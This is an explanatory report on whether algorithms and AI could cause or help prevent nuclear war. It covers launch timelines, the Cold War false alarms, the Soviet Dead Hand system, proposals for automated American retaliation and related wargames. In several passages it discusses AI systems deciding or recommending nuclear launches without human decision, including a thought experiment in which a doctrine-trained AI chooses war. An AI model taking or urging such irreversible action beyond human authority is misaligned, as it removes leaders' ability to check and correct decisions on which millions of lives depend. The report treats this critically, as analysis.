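# Could algorithms end up fighting a nuclear war, and could they help prevent one?

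## How is a nuclear launch decided, and where do algorithms come in?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs a way to detect an attack, a person or body with the authority to respond, and a way to send orders to the weapons crews. Computers have done part of this work since the Cold War. As artificial intelligence (AI) has improved, all nine governments have shown interest in using more of it in their armed forces, according to a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024).

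Some people fear that software that is fast, opaque or wrong could cause escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Others hope the same technology could help with crisis management, the work leaders and their staffs do to protect their interests in a confrontation while keeping it from becoming a war they do not want. Much depends on the type of algorithm and where it sits in the chain of decisions leading to a launch. An algorithm is any set of computer instructions that turns inputs into an output, from a fixed rule to a trained AI model. The American chain, which is the best documented, already contains many of them.

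### Authority, and the machinery that carries it

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though commentators often conflate them. Nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations through an established line of command. NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls command and control the "ways" and NC3 the "means". He lists five functions of command and control: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision is made.

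Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is made up of many separate systems, and the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, by Shanahan's count. At the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), a public event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the space policy specialist Sarah Mineiro put the Pentagon's total at over 200 programmes, from radios to satellites. She described one layer for everyday sensing and communication and another, the "thin line", that has to keep working through a first strike and the response to it. Together, these systems must ensure that the weapons always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise.

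The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear risk, points out that an enemy planning a first strike would aim at this network early. Nuclear explosions could also knock out cable, radio and satellite links together. This is why the United States has buried command posts at Raven Rock and Mount Weather, an airborne command post, and the "football", the case a military aide carries near the president.

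### One attack, minute by minute

The most detailed public timetable of the American response to a Russian missile attack is a reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer turned researcher. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives his figures, which are estimates with no official standing. The timetable starts at minute zero, when Russia launches intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

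An American satellite picks up the hot plume of a rising missile within about a minute. The data go straight to warning teams at several sites, including NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces; and the Pentagon's war room. Detecting a missile attack by satellite and radar before the warheads land is called early warning. By minute four, the teams must rate their confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat as none, medium or high.

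If the answer is medium or high, officers spend roughly the next five minutes reaching the president and connecting whichever advisers they can find to an emergency conference. At about minute nine, the STRATCOM commander takes a minute to describe the threat, the options for responding and their consequences, mainly how many Russian civilians each option would kill. The commander also recommends one of the options.

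Ground radars detect the missiles only after that, between minutes 10 and 15. If the radar data match the satellite data, the teams confirm the attack and computers refine the forecast of where the warheads will fall. Meanwhile, the president deliberates until about minute 17. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in the conference, but the authority to order a launch belongs to the president, and the military advisers must then transmit and carry out the order (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Blair adds that some advisers fail to join the call in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

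The president tells the war room which option to carry out, and staff there check the president's identity with a code. By minute 20 they have sent an order about half the length of a tweet to submarines, missile crews and bombers. Crews verify the order, set the targets and unlock the missiles by minute 22, and the ICBMs leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

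This process leaves almost no spare time. In Blair's account, the president has about seven minutes to decide, and briefers' updates take up some of that. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best. Mineiro argued at the CSIS debate that AI would give people longer to think by sorting the data faster. The possible gain looks modest on Blair's figures. Faster analysis could recover some of the three minutes between the satellite's detection and the first confidence report, but the next five go mostly to telephone calls, and no software can make a radar detect a missile still below its horizon.

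### Why the decision can take minutes or days

The time pressure comes from one option, launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it arrives. (American officials prefer "launch under attack". Some specialists reserve that term for a launch on stronger evidence, but the time available is much the same.) Silos do not move, so an enemy knows where to aim, and missiles still in them at minute 30 may be lost. In Blair's timeline, the first American submarine missiles leave at minute 35 or later, when Russian warheads are already exploding, and bombers based in the United States begin to attack eight to twelve hours after the start. A president who waited would therefore risk losing the silo missiles but could still retaliate, provided the command network survived.

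The National Security Archive (2019) published a declassified 1968 Air Force history suggesting that launch on warning was the best military response to a Soviet submarine attack on US missile silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations brought the posture into the nuclear war plan. It has a mixed effect on strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first or feels pressed to do so. Launch on warning removes some of that advantage because an attacker may hit empty silos, but it also requires a leader to decide based on sensor data, and sensors have been wrong before.

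Most decisions to use nuclear weapons would be made more slowly. Shanahan contrasts the minutes of launch on warning with situations in which leaders have days or weeks. A government losing a conventional war might consider tactical use, meaning limited strikes on military targets in a theatre of war, while its opponent works out how to respond. Strategic use, against an opponent's homeland or main forces, could follow much later or never. In such a crisis, the leader relies on intelligence reports, forecasts and staff plans built up over days, and the satellite alarm may play no part.

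Outsiders know less about the other two large nuclear powers. Russia has its own warning satellites and radars, and its published doctrine allows it to launch if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Soviet leaders feared that a first strike would destroy their command network, so they built a partly automatic backup, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to get launch orders through. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first and has traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so it could launch few of them quickly. The Pentagon believes that China is now building the sensors and forces for launch on warning, so China's timetable may come to resemble the American one.

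### Three kinds of algorithm

A fixed-rule program follows rules written by its developers. Under a hypothetical rule, the program would start tracking a heat source and alert the operator if the source was brighter than a set level, climbed at a certain speed and followed the path of a ballistic missile. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rule to see why. SIPRI traces such programs in American and Soviet nuclear systems back to the Cold War. Their drawback is that someone has to rewrite the rules whenever circumstances change.

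A trained classifier gets its rules from examples. Developers give it many past cases, usually labeled with the right answers, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits those cases. The model then sorts new cases by their similarity to the old ones. This suits patterns that nobody can write down as rules, such as the look of a ship in a satellite image or the sound of a submarine. Larger classifiers are hard to inspect, and they can fail on cases unlike anything in their training data.

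A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on very large amounts of text, that can answer questions, plan and play a role. Like a classifier, it learns from data, but instead of a label, perhaps with a probability, it returns prose such as a summary of the evidence, a forecast or a recommendation with reasons. It could therefore be used for decision support, which is software that gathers information, forecasts or suggests options while a person decides. SIPRI lists drawbacks including confident falsehoods and reasoning that is very hard to trace through billions of parameters.

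The table places the three along Blair's timeline. "Being tried" includes tools that a military has tested or asked industry to build, and some entries come from outside the nuclear chain.

| Step (minutes after launch) | In use | Being tried | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection (0–1) | Fixed rules that spot a launch and plot its path | Classifier that screens out false tracks | Classifiers that match a plume to known missiles or flag a faulty sensor |
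| First assessment (1–4) | Human judgement, with software that fuses sensor data | Trained models that merge satellite, radar and intelligence feeds | Language software that searches reports for signs of a threat |
| Conference and briefing (4–10) | People; no publicly known classifier or LLM | LLMs for summaries and wargames, outside the nuclear chain | AI decision support for commanders |
| Radar confirmation (10–15) | Fixed rules, and computed impact areas | Deep learning, a powerful form of training, for radar (India) | Automatic cross-checks against other sources |
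| Decision (10–17) | The president | Nothing publicly known | AI advisers |
| Order (17–20) | Fixed rules for secure message transmission | AI for the cybersecurity of NC3 | No prominent proposal |
| Launch (20–27) | Fixed rules for targeting and guidance | Nothing publicly known | No prominent proposal |

Trained models are used mostly at the start of the chain, where data are plentiful. Satellites produce some 1,200 false alarms for each real launch, according to Reim's Aviation Week article, *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*. The article describes a classifier developed by the contractor Northrop Grumman. The Space Force's Space Systems Command reported that in a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the method could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. It was due to enter use in 2025, but whether it did is unclear. Space Operations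 Command (2025) announced that a missile-warning squadron in Colorado had accepted new data-processing software that September, but that software may not include the classifier.

At the next step, NORAD's Pathfinder tool combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, count it among the uses of machine learning in early warning. They also write that language-processing software often analyses communications in NC3, but they don't name an example, so the table lists this use under proposals.

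The Pentagon wants a more ambitious system. In a call for bids that closed on 24 September 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit requested a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, software that merges video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports and shows the result within five seconds, preferably two. Its alerts should work with a human in the loop (an analyst who must approve an action before the system carries it out), with a person who only supervises, or with full automation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) discusses the project as a possible aid to nuclear early warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026) focuses more on conventional missile defence, where operators short of interceptors must quickly decide which targets to intercept. The same satellites and radars can serve both purposes, so a tool bought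 for one may end up informing the other.

### How far adoption had gone by 2026

American officials have disclosed their intentions for AI more readily than details of actual systems. Mishra and Reiner observe that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly. By 2025 STRATCOM was telling Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. In the same statement, it described a chance to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that its commander considered adoption incomplete.

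Experts disagree about whether AI is already part of NC3. In January 2025, Mineiro called it a "blanket fact" that it is, citing the signal processing behind missile warning. That September, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. They disagree largely because they define AI differently. Mineiro used the definition in American law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. The fixed rules that track missiles arguably qualify. Shanahan is concerned with newer models, but even if AI means only those, the claim is too strong, given the Space Force's classifier and STRATCOM's own testimony. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, makes a more useful distinction in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a recorded conversation.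 McGuire expects AI to spread through NC3, with large benefits for warning, and wants the prohibition to cover the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts who have written on AI and nuclear stability since 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that integrating AI into nuclear systems was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, for instance on NC3 cybersecurity. Their judgement carries some weight because Scharre spoke against more AI in NC3 at the CSIS debate and has no obvious motive to understate its progress, but the programmes are largely secret.

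Evidence from other countries is thinner, and most of it concerns related military uses of AI. SIPRI gathered reports of an AI control capability for Russia's S-500 air-defence system, Chinese combat simulations that use a commercial LLM, and French work on language models for military intelligence. It also found that researchers at the Russian defence ministry see the opacity and fragility of current models as a major constraint on using AI in the missile forces, and that Chinese defence experts regard untrustworthy AI as a roadblock for their military.

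The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) infers from contracts and commanders' remarks that AI is coming to the American arsenal through "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before launch. Its main evidence is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for a platform for strategic decisions. The magazine reports that about 25,000 of the product's 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate, or 78%. The contract shows that the Air Force is paying for forecasts of what adversaries will do, but not that those forecasts reach anyone in the nuclear chain of command.

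AI could influence a launch decision without being formally connected to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan considers it almost certain that AI will spread into systems next to NC3, such as intelligence sensors and conventional planning tools, and warns that leaders may not know it has shaped their understanding of events. Scharre and Depp's ranking places the Pentagon's effort in roughly the same areas. Planning and intelligence analysis have little effect during the half-hour of a missile attack, but in a crisis that lasts for days they supply most of what a president knows.

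## What did computers do in past nuclear alarms?

Computers gave both superpowers false signs of a nuclear attack during the Cold War. Declassified records and later histories cover four cases in some detail. Two occurred at NORAD, in November 1979 and June 1980, and a third at a Soviet satellite warning centre in September 1983. The fourth is RYAN, a Soviet intelligence programme that tried to forecast an American first strike through most of the 1980s. None involved machine learning. The software followed fixed rules or combined weights that people had chosen.

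### November 1979: a test on the live system

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The warning appeared at NORAD, the Pentagon's war room and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing software on the computers that handled live warnings, and a simulated attack had reached the operational displays. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes what the screens showed as an unmistakable all-out strike on command centres, bombers and silos.

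Staff caught the error by comparing the display with data that came directly from the sensors. Some sensors sent their readings straight to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD, and within 60 seconds officials at both places noticed that the readings did not match the display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had picked up nothing.

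Brown wrote that officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. In the meantime, ten fighters took off and the president's airborne command post took off without him, but no nuclear-armed bombers moved.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the alarm to test software that had moved into the live display, though nobody could explain how. Newspapers had mistakenly reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger, wrote the following March that tests had failed to reproduce the fault and that he could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but there was no money for one. Afterward it got a separate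 test site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

That autumn William Odom, a military aide at the White House, had opposed the new option of launch on warning because he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

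### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD continuously sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In 1980 a chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators who investigated (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

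At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but the SAC duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start their engines. The screen cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Then the screen showed 2,020 ICBMs, and twelve minutes after the first signal the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines. These later figures come from *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), which reconstructs the events from several declassified accounts that do not always agree.

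Senators Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes. In minute 24 the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, the kind that includes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off as a result. The senators describe the conference as a way of making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that too generous, since NORAD had assessed the data as false nine minutes earlier.

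A well-known story may belong to this night. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a 3 a.m. call about an all-out attack. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, but the hour fits the June alarm better.

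Three days later, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault when the false missiles appeared again. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), noted that staff had at least contained the alarm at a lower level this time. SAC stood its crews down 13 minutes after the others had closed their conference, though false readings had continued for most of that time.

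SAC was following its orders, which required the duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of attack. The new orders required him, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with the readings coming directly from the sensors. NORAD also removed the missile counts from its filler messages and installed a display so its staff could see what it was sending to others, which they previously could not. New software checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had continued despite these changes.

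### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when the computer reported an American missile launch. Four more reports followed. His centre had to validate warnings from Oko, a new satellite system, before they went to the main Soviet warning command.

Sunlight probably caused the alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) attributes it to a brief alignment of the satellite, the sun and an American missile base in Montana, which caused high clouds to reflect sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out natural light. A program that should have filtered out such reflections also failed, according to RFE/RL.

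Petrov said he judged the alarm false mainly because the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. His distrust was well informed because, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent much of his time adjusting Oko's software, which had entered service before it was fully ready.

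The radars could not immediately show whether the attack was real. They gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, while the satellites were meant to give about 30, so for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack, only the satellites would have detected it. Petrov had to rely on his beliefs about American strategy and about his own equipment. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

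The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably overstates his role. He had no authority to launch anything, several levels of command stood between him and the Soviet leadership, and specialists on Soviet forces doubt that Moscow would have launched missiles based on satellite data alone. But he could not be sure how his superiors would react if he confirmed the attack.

### RYAN: a forecast built on fear

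RYAN, an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", had two parts. One was a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed in the 1970s to compare Soviet and American power. The other was a worldwide watch for signs of a surprise attack, which the KGB began in 1981. It is unclear how many of the watch's reports, if any, were entered into the model.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret American review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the most detailed description of the model, based partly on information from defectors. The model combined 40,000 weighted items, chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. American power was set at 100. A Soviet score of 60 counted as safe and 70 as comfortable. By 1984 the score had reportedly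 dropped to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The data may have been accurate, and Soviet power was declining. But KGB analysts interpreted the threshold by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to strike first, and the model did not test that assumption. They therefore read a falling score as a growing danger of attack, although it measured only relative strength.

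The watch for warning signs had a similar flaw. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer analyse a 1984 KGB catalogue of 292 indicators, along with other files from the Stasi, the East German security service. Officers were to look for officials moving house suddenly, changes in military communications and the mass slaughter of cattle. Some of the signs matched how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war. Others would appear during any large exercise. In Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, troops put on protective gear and staff used new message formats for nuclear orders. Both matched entries in the later catalogue. A sign is evidence of an attack only if it is more common before attacks than at other times, and the KGB had no past nuclear attacks to check this against.

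Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, described the result as a vicious circle. Moscow told its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more of them. The Soviet and East German services saw the risk. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), the head of East German foreign intelligence recorded a meeting about the system. Schaefer and colleagues report that a KGB deputy director raised "the problem of not getting deceived" at that meeting. The files show no agreed ranking of the indicators and no solution to false positives.

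Officers at NORAD had declared a false alarm within minutes, but nobody ever did this with RYAN. Monthly reports continued until April 1989, well after relations with Washington had improved.

RYAN's influence on Soviet leaders is harder to establish. The CIA (1997) concluded that their fear of war was largely genuine, but that fear could as easily have led to RYAN as resulted from it. The advisory board found no sign that the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, had made plans based on the model's scores. The last chairman of the KGB dismissed RYAN as "window dressing" and said it produced regular reports that no country intended to attack in the next few days. If he was right, much of the output was reassuring. The case for a feedback loop rests mainly on Gordievsky's testimony and the programme's design, because historians still lack the Soviet reports from 1983.

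### Which of the checks could software make?

A program could apply each of Petrov's reasons as a rule. It could compare the number of missiles with the number in a plausible first strike, give less weight to a sensor in its first year of service, and hold back a high-confidence warning until radar confirmed the launch.

Confirmation by a separate sensor is the most useful of these checks. It exposed the American errors of 1979 and 1980, and would have exposed the Soviet one after some minutes. The American system was already designed around it. Judging an alarm by the number of missiles is much less safe. The false attack of 1979 would easily have passed that test, while a real attack by a few missiles, aimed at the leadership or launched without authority, would have failed it.

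Of the reasons for doubting an alarm, distrust of new equipment is the hardest to automate well. Petrov knew Oko's weaknesses because he worked on its software. A programmer could have given the system a low reliability score, but someone would have had to admit that it was unfinished, and Petrov's superiors had put it into service anyway.

Software could not have fixed RYAN by applying its rules more consistently. A trained model would have needed examples of real preparations for nuclear attack, and none existed. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) writes that current AI has the same problem, because there is so little data on nuclear crises that a system trained on other crises may misread one.

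Hart and Goldwater found the human response to the 1980 alarms reassuring. In their view, people caught the machines' errors and the United States was never close to war. Podvig is less reassured, because the operators continued through their checklists over a few random numbers on one screen, even though they had direct sensor data showing no attack. He asks what would have happened if an advanced AI system had instead produced a full assessment of the situation. Calling NORAD might not have helped much if its staff did not know how the software had reached its conclusion.

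Podvig's point also applies to tools such as NORAD's Pathfinder, which combine data from many sensors into one picture. Officers caught the errors in 1979 and 1980 because they could compare the processed picture with separate feeds. A merged display is safer if officers can still see those feeds.

### Would an AI trained on Cold War doctrine have launched?

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Petrov's alarm and Able Archer to argue against letting AI decide on nuclear use. The essay argues that in each case somebody showed better judgement than the doctrine of the day, and that an AI trained on that doctrine might have chosen war. This is a thought experiment, so how convincing it is depends on what the doctrine was and what job the AI would have had.

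The Cuban missile crisis supports the argument best. Almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet missile sites, without knowing how many nuclear weapons were already on the island. A model trained on their views would probably have recommended strikes too. Kennedy instead chose a naval blockade and secret diplomacy. But since he overruled his advisers, he could also have overruled a machine that agreed with them. The danger lies in giving a machine the president's authority, or in a president with less confidence in his own judgement following its advice.

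Petrov's case is weaker evidence than the essay suggests. The essay assumes that Soviet doctrine called for immediate retaliation against any incoming attack, which specialists on the Soviet forces dispute. Petrov rejected the alarm mainly because he believed that a nuclear war would begin with a massive strike, which was conventional strategic thinking. A machine trained on that belief might have rejected the alarm too. The essay replies, reasonably, that a different officer or an AI could have read five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership.

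The Soviet Union responded to the Able Archer exercise by putting some of its air forces on heightened alert. An American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind. The essay argues that an AI would probably have recommended at least an American nuclear alert, and might even have chosen war. An alert is much less serious than a launch, but it could have alarmed Moscow further. The advisory board's review partly supports the prediction of an alert. It found that the officers in charge had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", and that American intelligence was still dismissing Soviet fears as propaganda in 1984. An AI trained on those assessments would have learned to make the same mistake.

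The essay concedes that a very good AI might have recommended restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people. Humans also absorb doctrine. SAC, for example, started its bombers' engines during an alarm that NORAD was trying to reproduce. The cases are a good argument against letting a machine decide whether to launch, because then nobody like Kennedy or Perroots could depart from the doctrine. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI adviser would be better or worse than the advisers leaders already have.

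### The alarms that left no record

None of these alarms led to a nuclear launch, but the record may be skewed toward safe outcomes because a nuclear war could have left few historians to study it. The 1979 alarm, the two in June 1980 and Petrov's were all handled safely, but four successes are too few to show that people reliably catch such errors. If people failed one time in five, they would still get through four alarms safely about 41% of the time.

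The timing may also have helped, because the American alarms came when there was no military confrontation with Moscow. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied them, argues that officers might have gone further if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension.

The record is also incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD did not log false messages that its own computers generated, though its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. Soviet archives on warning failures remain largely closed, and much of what historians know about RYAN comes from East German files.

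Publicity also skews the record toward failures. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms went to the next level, and one of those concerned real Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise. Historians have studied the few dramatic failures closely, but nobody has published a comparable account of the false signals that software and routine procedure filtered out before an officer had to make a difficult decision.

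## Would any government let a machine launch nuclear weapons?

A government might automate a launch because it fears that an enemy will kill everyone who could order one. Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation of retaliation. An enemy might hope to avoid retaliation by destroying the leadership and its communications in the first minutes, which specialists call decapitation. A government can prepare for this by authorizing officers in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. It can also choose delegation, which means giving a machine the authority to order or carry out a launch without a new human decision. The Soviet Union built a system with elements of both.

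### The Soviet Dead Hand

The best-known account of Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", is the journalist Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article in *Wired*. One of his main sources was Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. *Delegating Destruction*, by the American political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), gives a shorter description that agrees on the main steps.

Perimeter normally lay idle until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether the communications links to the leadership still worked. Working links suggested that someone with authority was alive, so if no more signs of attack appeared for a while (15 minutes to an hour, in Thompson's account), the system shut down. If the links were dead, it passed the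 authority to launch to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing everyone who would normally have had to approve. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to any surviving nuclear forces.

People therefore acted twice, first to switch Perimeter on and then to fire the rockets. The machine determined only whether launch authority had moved to the bunker. This may be why Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter semi-autonomous in one passage and use it in another as an example of giving launch authority to junior commanders.

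Accounts differ on how close the Soviet Union came to removing people from the launch decision altogether. The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but that the leadership chose to keep officers in the bunker. It is unclear how much choice those officers had. If their orders were to fire once certain conditions held, they would have been carrying out a decision others had made in advance, though they could still have refused.

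The system's current status is also uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, which is odd for a deterrent, because a threat deters only those who know about it. Yarynich told Thompson that the system was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true and he was killed. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and no launch. On this account, Perimeter was an alternative to launch on warning, and it would have made an alarm like Petrov's less dangerous. It could still lead to a mistaken launch, but only if the sensors wrongly detected nuclear explosions, the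 links to Moscow were down at the same time, and the officers in the bunker believed the result.

North Korea has put a similar threat into law. Its 2022 statute on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The statute does not define "automatically", which could refer to standing orders to officers as easily as to a launch by computer.

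### An American version?

In 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. They worried mainly that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and send an order. An enemy that expected the American command system to fail in that time might be tempted to strike. Lowther and McGiffin therefore proposed an AI system, with responses settled in advance, that could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces fast enough to remove that temptation. They have since made the same case in a second article.

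The proposal shares Perimeter's nickname but could be considerably more dangerous. Perimeter required both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with Moscow. A system fast enough to act before the enemy's weapons arrive would in effect launch on warning without the president, and it would have to rely on the same kind of data that was wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

Most of the replies concern error. Depp and Scharre, writing in War on the Rocks in 2024, argued that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that led Petrov to doubt his computer, so a false alarm could go unquestioned. Schwartz and Horowitz add examples from civilian life. Automated flight-control software contributed to the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, faster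 than people could step in. The market later recovered, but the destruction caused by a mistaken nuclear launch could not be undone.

Another objection is that the system could be hacked. An intruder could try to set it off, and an enemy planning a first strike could try to disable it. If the enemy succeeded, the system would no longer guarantee retaliation, which was the reason for building it.

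The United States also needs such a system less than the proposal implies, because its submarines could still retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin can answer that submarines still need an order, which decapitation would prevent. But the government can make sure that an order gets through without automating the decision. It can protect the communications network better, keep a successor to the president somewhere safe, or give senior officers conditional authority. An officer might misuse that authority, but a person would still be able to doubt the evidence.

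Schwartz and Horowitz write that nearly all scholars who are relatively hopeful about AI in nuclear systems still see a substantial risk in removing people from decisions on nuclear use. Lowther and McGiffin are among the few exceptions. But people managing a crisis may see this differently from scholars.

### What players did when they feared losing command

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who designs wargames, tested this with her colleagues Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. A wargame is a structured simulation in which players make the decisions of a conflict and see the consequences. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports on their series of games, in which 580 players acted as the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command network,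 and whether it learned that its own network was vulnerable in the same way.

Teams with a vulnerable network showed no immediate urge to launch first, despite the common fear that leaders who doubt their own network will fire while they still can. But the vulnerability encouraged them to give launch authority to subordinates in advance or to automate it, so that retaliation would not depend on the network. The researchers considered this dangerous because it makes accidental use more likely. They were more worried about the teams that had the cyber weapon, because those teams became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

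The players followed the same reasoning that led to Perimeter, although nobody had recommended a dead hand to them. The games are therefore better evidence than any essay that automating retaliation is tempting. They are weaker evidence of what a government would do, because a team can choose automation in an afternoon and never has to pay for the system, test it or live with it for 30 years. The games also show a demand for guaranteed retaliation more clearly than a demand for machines, since officers given launch authority in advance would meet the same need.

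### Giving up control to make a threat believable

Perimeter was defensive, since it could act only after an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz are concerned with a government that uses automation to coerce other countries. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their August 2026 article for a general audience, restates the problem with the example of Russia invading a country such as Estonia or Poland and threatening a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes.

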